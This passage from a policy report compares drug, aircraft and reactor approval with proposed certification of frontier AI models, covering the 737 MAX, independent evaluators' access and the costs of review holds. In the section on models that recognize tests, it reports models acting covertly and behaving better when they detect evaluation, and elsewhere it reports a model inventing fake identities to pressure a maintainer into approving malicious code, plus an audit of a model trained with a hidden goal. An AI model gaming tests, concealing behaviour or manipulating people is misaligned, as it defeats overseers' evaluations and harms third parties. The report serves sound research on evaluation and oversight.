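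The company then submits the data on individual patients, along with details of how it makes the drug. FDA doctors and statisticians redo the main analyses, and inspectors visit factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. The agency can approve the drug, or refuse and explain what is missing.

Even a good trial can miss rare side effects. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody will die of it in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people. The company therefore has to keep reporting side effects after approval, and the FDA can demand more studies or take the drug off the market.

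### Certifying a new aircraft

A manufacturer with a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate. The two first settle the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most come from standard regulations, which can be very specific. *Certified Safe* quotes one that requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has an unusual feature that the regulations do not cover, the FAA adds special conditions. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them, including one for the stairs between its two decks.

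Next, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on how to show that the aircraft meets each requirement, whether by calculation, laboratory test, flight test or inspection. The manufacturer then does the work, showing, for example, that the wings can carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service and that a full cabin of people can get out in 90 seconds using half the exits. FAA engineers review the results and watch some of the tests, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft themselves.

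If the design meets every requirement, the FAA issues the certificate. The manufacturer needs a separate approval for its production line. It must also report serious failures in service, and the FAA can order changes to every aircraft of that type or ground them all.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

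A simple formula called the rule of three shows how much a clean record proves. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is

*(1 − p)^n*

Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if nothing fails in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 at that confidence takes 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

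To show by flight testing that failures occur no more than once in a billion hours, the manufacturer would need to fly three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. The test flights for a new airliner total a few thousand hours. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the manufacturer could rule out only a rate worse than one failure per 1,000 hours, a million times the target rate.

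Manufacturers therefore rely on analysis. They use service records to estimate how often each part fails, and work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But this calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If a fire that disables both systems breaks out once in 10 million hours, the rate of double failure is 100 times the target, however reliable each system is on its own.

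This method doesn't work well for software, which does not wear out at a known rate. Aviation authorities therefore require a disciplined development process instead of a failure probability. The rules are strictest for software whose errors could destroy the aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to need very little retraining, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator sessions.

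The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it has long let private individuals and companies act for it. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of its own employees who could approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members, but Boeing paid those members and its managers supervised them. As work on the MAX went on, the FAA handed Boeing more of the certification, eventually including MCAS.

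In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees and needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate. In 2016 Boeing extended the system to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the tail by 2.5 degrees based on a reading from one sensor. Boeing did not send the FAA a new formal safety assessment, and important FAA officials still believed MCAS was the weaker original version. The agency also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. *Certified Safe* adds that Boeing had persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the aircraft from one of its certification requirements.

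Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a false activation of MCAS within seconds, so it did not class one as catastrophic. A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds in a 2012 simulator session and had described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian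 Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on March 13, after many other countries, and kept the plane grounded until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and activated only once each time the nose rose too far, and pilots had to train in a simulator. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training was necessary.

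Congress had changed the law a few weeks earlier. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system like MCAS. The FAA must review the most critical features, including assumptions about how pilots will react, before it delegates their certification. The law also forbids managers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA. In 2024 an expert panel set up by Congress found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but not eliminated them.

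### How to tell that delegation is failing

Several signs of trouble were visible before the first crash. One was that the documents no longer matched the aircraft. FAA officials were working from a figure of 0.6 degrees when the real one was 2.5. Checking a few key numbers in the file against the product takes little effort and would have caught the discrepancy.

The FAA also delegated the wrong work. Delegation makes sense for parts that officials have seen many times, such as seats and doors. When an agency under pressure starts to delegate the newest part of a design, it does so because it lacks staff, whatever reason it gives.

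The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also gave warnings. In an internal company survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had seen signs of undue pressure. Regulators could run such surveys themselves every year, and ask how often a company's testers have refused to approve something. If the testers never refuse, it is more likely that they have stopped objecting than that everything they reviewed deserved approval.

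Finally, Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if the regulator found that pilots needed simulator training. A regulator should be most reluctant to delegate questions when the applicant has so much at stake in the answer. An AI developer that had promised investors a release date would be in a similar position.

### A certificate for AI models

Cole Salvador based the scheme in *Certified Safe* mainly on aircraft certification. To get permission to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer would have to describe the model, its training data, the security of the data center and the safety precautions. It would also have to predict the model's test scores at several points during training, with a margin of error for each score.

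If the model turned out to be much more capable than predicted, the regulator could demand better security or pause training. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world when training is a third complete. Comparing predictions with results would be useful even without the rest of the scheme, because a developer that can't predict what its model will be able to do probably can't predict what precautions it will need.

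While the model trained, the regulator would write a certification basis, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each requirement in it. The requirements would depend on the intended use. A public chatbot would face stricter limits on biased answers than a model for a few trusted employees. A model that could browse the internet by itself might need special conditions, as the A380's stairs did.

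The developer would then run the experiments. The regulator would have full access to the model, repeat a secretly chosen sample of the experiments and add private tests. A successful applicant would get a deployment card listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. The developer would also have to report incidents and retest the model periodically, in case new software built around the model had made it more capable.

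Salvador rates 12 difficulties with the scheme and thinks five are serious enough that it won't work without much more research. Two of the five are that nobody knows how to write a list of requirements that covers every important danger, and that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model meets each one. The FAA's list reflects about a century of accidents, and its items are easy to check, such as whether emergency lights stay on for 10 minutes. There is no similarly easy test for whether a model deceives its users.

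A frontier model seems to combine the harder part of drug approval with the harder part of aircraft certification. Developers have to test it much like a drug, by observing what it does, because they cannot trace most of its behavior to parts with known failure rates. But if it could cause a catastrophe, the public will want a safety standard closer to the one for aircraft.

### What tests of AI models can show

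Tests can readily show that a model is able to do something. If it breaks into a well-defended computer in a test, that result is enough to show it has the skill, without any statistics. Tests can also show whether safeguards are improving. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that this took its experts 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

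Failing to find a problem proves much less than finding one, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to perform as well as it can.

The rule of three is of limited help here. Running 30,000 tests on a chatbot costs little compared with flying an airliner for 30,000 hours. If none of the tests produces a dangerous answer, the developer can claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, provided the tests resemble real use. But with 100 million conversations a day, that would still allow 10,000 dangerous answers daily. People who want dangerous answers also search for questions that work and share them, so an average failure rate is weak evidence of what a determined attacker can do.

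#### Models that recognize tests

Some models behave differently when they detect a test. In 2025, researchers led by Joe Needham gave several models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. In random pairs of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found the same year that this can change the result. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But remarks that it might be in a test also appeared more often in the model's written reasoning. When the researchers removed these remarks, the model acted covertly more often. Some of the apparent improvement was therefore probably just better behavior under observation.

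As *Certified Safe* recounts, Volkswagen deliberately fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so an honest developer could also end up with misleading test results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to sabotage the people using it. METR agreed that the risk was low, but was concerned that the model's awareness of tests had weakened some of the evidence.

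Testers can make their tests more realistic, often by building them from real conversations. They can also suppress the model's internal signals associated with recognizing a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more. These methods make a good result more believable, but nobody yet knows how much hidden misbehavior they would miss.

#### When there is no good test

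Developers sometimes rely on softer evidence, such as surveys. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a survey about how people used its model, that the risk from AI automating its own research was low. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, imprecise questions and framing. METR's own 2025 experiment had given it reason to doubt such surveys. Experienced programmers in the experiment thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

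Drug regulators learned long ago not to rely on patients' impressions without a comparison group. An AI authority could likewise refuse to accept employees' impressions as the main evidence for a safety claim.

### What an outside evaluator gets to see

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of work for one person, far less than the FDA puts into a new drug.

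METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the work down. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the remaining evidence is much weaker. It consists mainly of an index of test scores, and the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the data. Anyone outside the company has to trust METR's judgment about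 the redacted evidence.

METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined.

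The access still revealed information that outsiders could not have learned on their own. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its best estimate just below 2 but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

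#### The terms of access

Evaluators can have very different kinds of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In the autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models.

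Control over publication varies too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. The company could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. In October it offered METR better terms, including access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Dmytro Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026, in Ukrainian). Anthropic gave up its veto and can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

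*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before these terms were public, concludes that it isn't. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take away what powers METR has, and that some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties, Gyges argues, would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's findings on the early warning threshold suggest that it can still reach conclusions a company might not like. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, because an evaluator that works by invitation can't demand a document or stop a release.

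Drug companies give the FDA their trade secrets, which the agency uses to reach a decision but keeps confidential. An AI authority could read Anthropic's redacted material on the same terms. Rivals would learn nothing, and the public would at least know that someone with legal powers had seen the evidence. For now, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

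### Choosing who runs the tests

Developers know their own models best, and they can test them throughout training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI relies heavily on this knowledge. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies can check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, supports this approach but says the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Without that, companies would mostly be testing their own models, and they lose money when those models fail.

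Government testers do not have that conflict, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that no company should have. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and an agency with too few experts may end up delegating the work, as the FAA did. Official tests can also go wrong. According to an Anthropic account relayed in Bot Mutiny, the company's Claude Mythos 5 model invented fake identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

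Licensed private testers can hire more freely and work for several countries at once. The main danger is that they come to depend on the companies they inspect. European law lets private bodies certify medical devices, and manufacturers choose and pay them. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV had announced its visits in advance and had not tested the implants. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found it negligent.

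An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

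An AI authority could copy this directly. Developers would run the full set of tests and pay into a fund, and the authority would assign private testers, paid from the fund, to repeat many of them. Its own staff would handle tests involving weapons and tests of any ability that earlier models did not have. The FAA delegated the review of MCAS when it was one of the least familiar systems on the aircraft. To avoid repeating that mistake, an AI authority should delegate a new kind of test only after its own officials have run it several times.

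## Counting what approval costs in money and time

Applicants for approval pay to prepare the evidence, and the authority pays staff to review it. The people the product would help have to wait until it is approved. Some makers never submit good products because they expect approval to cost more than the products would earn.

Company accounts and agency budgets record much of the cost of producing and reviewing evidence. Economists have to estimate the cost of delay, and nobody has a reliable figure for products that developers never submitted for approval.

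### What it costs to develop a drug

The best-known estimate is about $2.6 billion for each approved drug, from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. Ten multinational companies gave them confidential figures on 106 drugs. Phase 1 trials cost an average of $25.3 million per drug. About 60% of the drugs went on to phase 2, at $58.6 million each, and 21% reached phase 3, at $255.4 million each. The expected spending on each drug that entered human trials was therefore

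*25.3 + (0.595 × 58.6) + (0.211 × 255.4) ≈ $114 million*

Only 11.8% of these drugs would win approval, so companies spent about $965 million on trials for each approved drug. Laboratory and animal research added $430 million, bringing total spending to $1.4 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion is the return investors could have earned elsewhere, at 10.5% a year after inflation, while they waited for the drug to reach the market.

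Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, used the public accounts of listed companies instead. They found usable figures for 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018, and estimated a mean cost of $1.56 billion per drug and a median of $1.14 billion. A correction in 2022 raised these estimates from the figures that the LSE, Wouters's university, announced in 2020.

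DiMasi's mean estimate is $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars, about $1.2 billion higher than that of Wouters and colleagues. They differ partly because the large companies in DiMasi's survey spent more on trials, and because Wouters and colleagues assumed a higher success rate, 13.8%.

Research before human trials seems to affect the estimates most. DiMasi and colleagues attributed 43% of the total cost to it, but companies often don't assign early research to a particular drug in their public accounts. When Wouters and colleagues applied the 43% share to all their drugs, their mean rose to $2.6 billion. Public accounts probably leave out some costs, but outsiders cannot check DiMasi's confidential figures. His research center at Tufts University also gets some of its funding from drug companies.

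Two newer studies produced lower cost estimates than DiMasi's. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) based its estimate on prices in actual contracts for clinical trials. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimated what companies spend per patient per month and applied that figure to 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019.

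| Study | Main data | Mean cost per approved drug | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | Confidential company survey | $2.56 billion (2013 dollars) | Not reported |
| Wouters and colleagues | Public accounts | $1.56 billion (2018 dollars) | $1.14 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Trial contracts | $0.88 billion (2018 dollars) | Not reported |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Public accounts and trial sizes | $1.31 billion (2019 dollars) | $0.71 billion |

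A few very expensive drugs pull up the mean development cost. It fell by about a quarter when Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, so the median is a better guide to what a typical drug costs.

The FDA's review is a small part of the cost of developing a drug. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that one successful drug costs $173 million in cash, excluding failures and the cost of capital. Clinical trials made up 68% of that, and the FDA application and review 1.5%.

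These figures all include testing that companies would do even without an approval rule. Without the FDA, a company would still want to know whether its drug worked, and doctors and insurers would still ask for evidence. The cost of the rule is only the cost of the extra testing it causes. Likewise, the cost of an approval rule for AI would be only the cost of testing beyond what developers already do for their own reasons.

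### Certifying NuScale's reactor

The American company NuScale designed a small reactor that factories could build in modules. According to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing its application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The application was 12,000 pages long, and the company supplied another two million pages for the NRC to audit. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* mentions more than $400 million in federal funding for small reactors since 2014. This funding may overlap with the $500 million NuScale spent.

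The NRC accepted the application in March 2017. Its engineers finished their safety review in August 2020, within the 42 months the NRC had planned. But the agency certifies a reactor design by issuing a regulation, which has its own procedure. The Department of Energy expected that procedure to end by August 2021. The final rule came out in January 2023 and took effect in late February, as Fortune (2023) reported. Certification took almost six years, including two and a half after the engineers had finished.

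By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed a new review. The NRC approved that version in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. A customer still needs permission to build and operate a plant.

NuScale can spread its $500 million cost over every plant it sells, so selling ten would bring it down to $50 million each. An AI developer can likewise spread the cost of approval over all its users, but it may replace the model within months, whereas a reactor design can sell for decades.

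### How far safety rules explain construction costs

Regulation can also make a reactor more expensive to build. In the United States, construction costs rose even when companies built the same design repeatedly, which should have lowered them. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in all four standard designs it examined.

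Indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than equipment, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. A government database from the time lists several causes, including new safety rules, constant redesign to meet them, and low worker morale.

To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work. Most of the rest came from research and redesign, and from workers becoming less productive for other reasons. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way.

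The 30% figure probably understates the effect of safety rules. The redesign, for example, was partly meant to let the reactor cool itself in an emergency. The figure also doesn't apply to a whole plant, since the containment building made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

The redesigns suggest that AI developers can plan for a strict requirement if they know about it before training begins, but may have to repeat months of work if the requirement changes midway through.

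### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the 1980s the FDA took about two and a half years to review a new drug, according to Olson (2002). Drug companies and patient groups complained, especially AIDS activists. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews so that it could hire more staff. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* calculates that the average approval time fell from 31.3 months in 1985–1992 to 20.8 months in 1993–1996.

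If the FDA misses one of these deadlines, the drug stays off the market, whereas under the 1938 drug law it could be sold. An AI law could also set deadlines to put pressure on the authority without allowing a model to be released before the authority has finished checking it.

The fee for a drug application with clinical data is about $4.6 million in fiscal year 2027, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Companies have good reason to pay it, because a shorter review can save them more than the fee. DiMasi and colleagues found that the average review shortened from 18.2 to 16.0 months between two groups of drugs. By their method, that change alone saved about $31 million per approved drug, because investors got their money back sooner.

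It is less clear whether the fees themselves caused the improvement. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA 'has no impact on approval times'* (2003) describes a study of 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 that found no effect from the act. The researchers also tracked the number of FDA reviewers. Hiring more reviewers may speed up decisions regardless of who pays the reviewers, which would explain both results.

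Faster reviews under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act could also let through a greater number of dangerous drugs. Philipson and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at about 56,000 years, even when they blamed the act for all the harm from drugs approved under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. Deadlines seem to work best when the agency has enough staff to meet them without rushing at the end.

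An AI authority funded by fees would depend on only a handful of applicants. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, and the authority might hesitate to offend any of them. Congress could avoid this by fixing the fees in advance and covering any shortfall from taxes.

### The 2025 deadline for reactors

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Utility Dive reported that permits to build and operate a plant could take 30 months or longer at the time. The NRC approved NuScale's second design only days after the order, so the order can't explain why the approval came early.

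TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming is a better test. The NRC finished its safety review in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application, instead of the 27 it had planned. It issued the construction permit in March 2026. The review had already been under way for a year when Trump signed the order, and a 2024 law also required the NRC to work faster, so the order accounts for only part of the speedup. TerraPower still needs a license to operate the plant. It will take years to learn whether faster reviews miss more problems.

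### Products that arrive late or never

Patients can die waiting for approval of a product that treats a fatal disease. In *Medical Devices* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011), Paul Citron, a former executive at the device maker Medtronic, describes three implants that American patients received 29 to 44 months after Europeans. His strongest case is a replacement heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel in patients too frail for open-heart surgery. European regulators approved it in 2007, and the FDA approved it in November 2011. In a trial, the valve cut deaths within a year by 20 percentage points, which implies about 200 more deaths within a year for every 1,000 eligible patients who went without it.

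The delay did a great deal of harm, but some of it went into learning that the valve worked. The 20-point figure comes from a randomized trial that the manufacturer ran for its American application, and Europe had approved the valve without that evidence. European regulators also approved devices that turned out badly, including the French breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

Citron also cites a study of 42 applications for high-risk devices. The FDA turned down seven, five of which Europe had already approved. Citron points out that the FDA had not found these devices unsafe. But some of the trials had missed their main goals, so European patients may have had surgery for devices that did little good.

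Products that nobody submits are harder to count. If a company must spend $60 million on evidence for a new implant and has a 60% chance of approval, it needs to expect at least $100 million in profit from an approved implant to break even. A company that expects only $80 million because the disease is rare will drop the project, however much the implant would have helped patients. Citron argues that companies facing such costs turn to small improvements in existing products, which the FDA approves faster. Establishing the effect on innovation as a whole would require separate evidence.

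### Two kinds of mistake

An authority can approve a harmful product or block a good one. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. With the same evidence, making one less likely usually makes the other more likely. Better evidence can reduce both, but collecting it takes more time and money.

Blocking a good product attracts much less attention than approving a dangerous one. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, journalists and lawyers can find the victims. If a patient dies while a useful drug is waiting for approval, the death certificate gives the disease as the cause, and few families would ever learn that the drug might have helped.

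Interest groups can make this worse. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017) draws on the lawyer Peter Huber, who distinguished regulators that remove dangerous products already on sale from "gatekeepers" that decide what may enter the market. Established companies fight an agency that removes their products, but they may support a gatekeeper because it mostly keeps out newcomers that would compete with them.

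The AIDS activists were an exception, since they knew what disease they had and which drugs they were waiting for. Frontier AI may be another. The companies waiting for approval would be among the richest in the world, and millions of customers would notice if a new model were late. Some of the harms, such as fraud committed with an altered model, would be hard to trace. An AI authority could therefore face more pressure than the FDA to approve too much.

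### How strong the proof should be

The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat looked for the trial standard that would do patients the least total harm in 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They counted both the side effects of useless drugs and the loss to patients when a trial rejects a good one. The usual standard gives a drug with no effect a 2.5% chance of passing a trial.

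For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best standard gave a useless drug a 24–28% chance of passing. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the chance was only 1.2–1.5%. The usual 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

The results depend on how the researchers weighed side effects against lost years of life, but in principle the authority should accept weaker evidence when people have little to lose from a useless product and a lot to gain from a good one.

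AI differs from drugs in who bears the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer would suffer if a regulator approved a harmful drug or held back a good one, and can weigh those risks. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who never used the model. The risk to them should count in full, even if the model's users would accept it.

### Approval when the authority can withdraw it

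Besides approving or blocking a product, an authority can first approve it and later withdraw it. Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani model this in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022).

In their model, nobody knows at first whether a product is good. Before release, the firm runs costly experiments. It can release the product once the evidence of safety is strong enough, and it gives up if the results are bad enough. After release, people keep learning from the product's use, and the firm or the authority can withdraw it if the new evidence is bad.

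An authority that can withdraw approval can reasonably approve on weaker evidence, since a mistaken approval does not have to last. This works best if people learn about problems quickly after release and withdrawal is cheap. If problems take years to appear, or nobody can undo the release, the authority should demand more evidence before approving.

In the model, the role of liability also depends on how much a product benefits people other than the firm. When those benefits are large, Henry and colleagues recommend protecting the firm from liability, because the threat of damages would discourage it from developing the product. When they are small, liability is useful because it stops firms from taking too many risks. Shavell, by contrast, argues for liability mainly because it gets firms to take care. A frontier AI model could bring large outside benefits and also do enormous harm, so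 a general exemption from liability would be hard to justify on this argument.

A developer can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall open weights. The same test results could therefore be good enough for a hosted release but not for publishing the weights. Even switching off a hosted model helps only if someone notices the problem before the worst harm happens.

### When it pays to hold a model

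A simple calculation shows when it is worth holding a finished model for review. The numbers here are illustrative and are not estimates of any real model. A hold pays if

*p × d × H > B × T*

where *p* is the chance that the model would cause a serious harm if the developer released it at once, *d* is the chance that review would prevent that harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *B* is the benefit lost each day, and *T* is the length of the hold in days.

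If the public loses $50 million for each day without the model, a 30-day hold for review costs $1.5 billion. Suppose the model could cause $100 billion in harm, and review has a 50% chance of preventing it. If *p* is the probability that the model would cause this harm without review, the expected benefit of review is *p* × $50 billion. That exceeds the cost of the hold if *p* is more than 1.5 ÷ 50, or 3%. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths.

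Changing one number at a time gives very different answers:

| Change | Hold pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Hold lasts 7 days | 0.7% |
| Hold lasts 90 days | 9% |
| Benefit lost is $5 million a day | 0.3% |
| Benefit lost is $200 million a day | 12% |
| Review prevents 90% of such harms | 1.7% |
| Review prevents 10% of such harms | 15% |
| Harm is $1 trillion | 0.3% |
| Harm is $10 billion | 30% |

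A 30-day hold costs $1.5 billion and averts half the expected harm, so it isn't worth the money if the harm would be below $3 billion, even if that harm is certain. If the developer could limit the damage to $20 billion by switching off a hosted model, the hold would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeded 15%. The threshold would stay at 3% for a model with open weights, because the developer couldn't switch it off.

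The formula leaves out some smaller costs. Suppose the review requires $50 million of extra testing and has a 2% chance of wrongly holding a safe model for another 100 days, an expected cost of $100 million. Including both costs raises the threshold only from 3% to 3.3%. Wrongly blocking a model for years would matter much more.

The authority should also ask whether the last days of a hold prevent as much harm as the first. Suppose the chance of harm is 3%, and ten days of testing would prevent 40% of such harms, while another 20 days would raise this only to 50%. The first ten days prevent $1.2 billion of expected harm and cost $500 million. The next 20 prevent another $300 million but cost $1 billion. The full 30-day hold therefore breaks even, while a ten-day hold has a net benefit of $700 million.

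#### The numbers nobody knows

The authority can control only one input, the length of the hold. It can also reduce the delay by testing the model during training, since only the extra days after the developer is ready count toward the delay.

Economists could roughly estimate the daily benefit of a new model. Revenue is a starting point, although many users would be willing to pay more than they do. But people can keep using the previous model during the hold, so the loss is only the difference in benefit between the two, which might be very little for a small upgrade.

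The chance that review works is largely unknown, but researchers can measure it in artificial cases by planting a problem and seeing whether testers find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. This is useful evidence, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

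The chance and size of a catastrophe are the hardest inputs to estimate, because there is no record of AI catastrophes. If the chance of a $100 billion harm is 0.1%, the 30-day hold prevents $50 million of expected harm, which would justify only one day's delay. If the chance is 10%, it prevents $5 billion, more than three times what the delay costs. Anyone who supports or opposes a hold should therefore state the probability they assume.

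## Measuring what approval does to innovation

Requiring approval delays the release of finished models, and it may also change what companies try to build. Some will drop risky projects because they expect a long review. Others may start projects they would otherwise have avoided, because customers trust a product more once an authority has checked it.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

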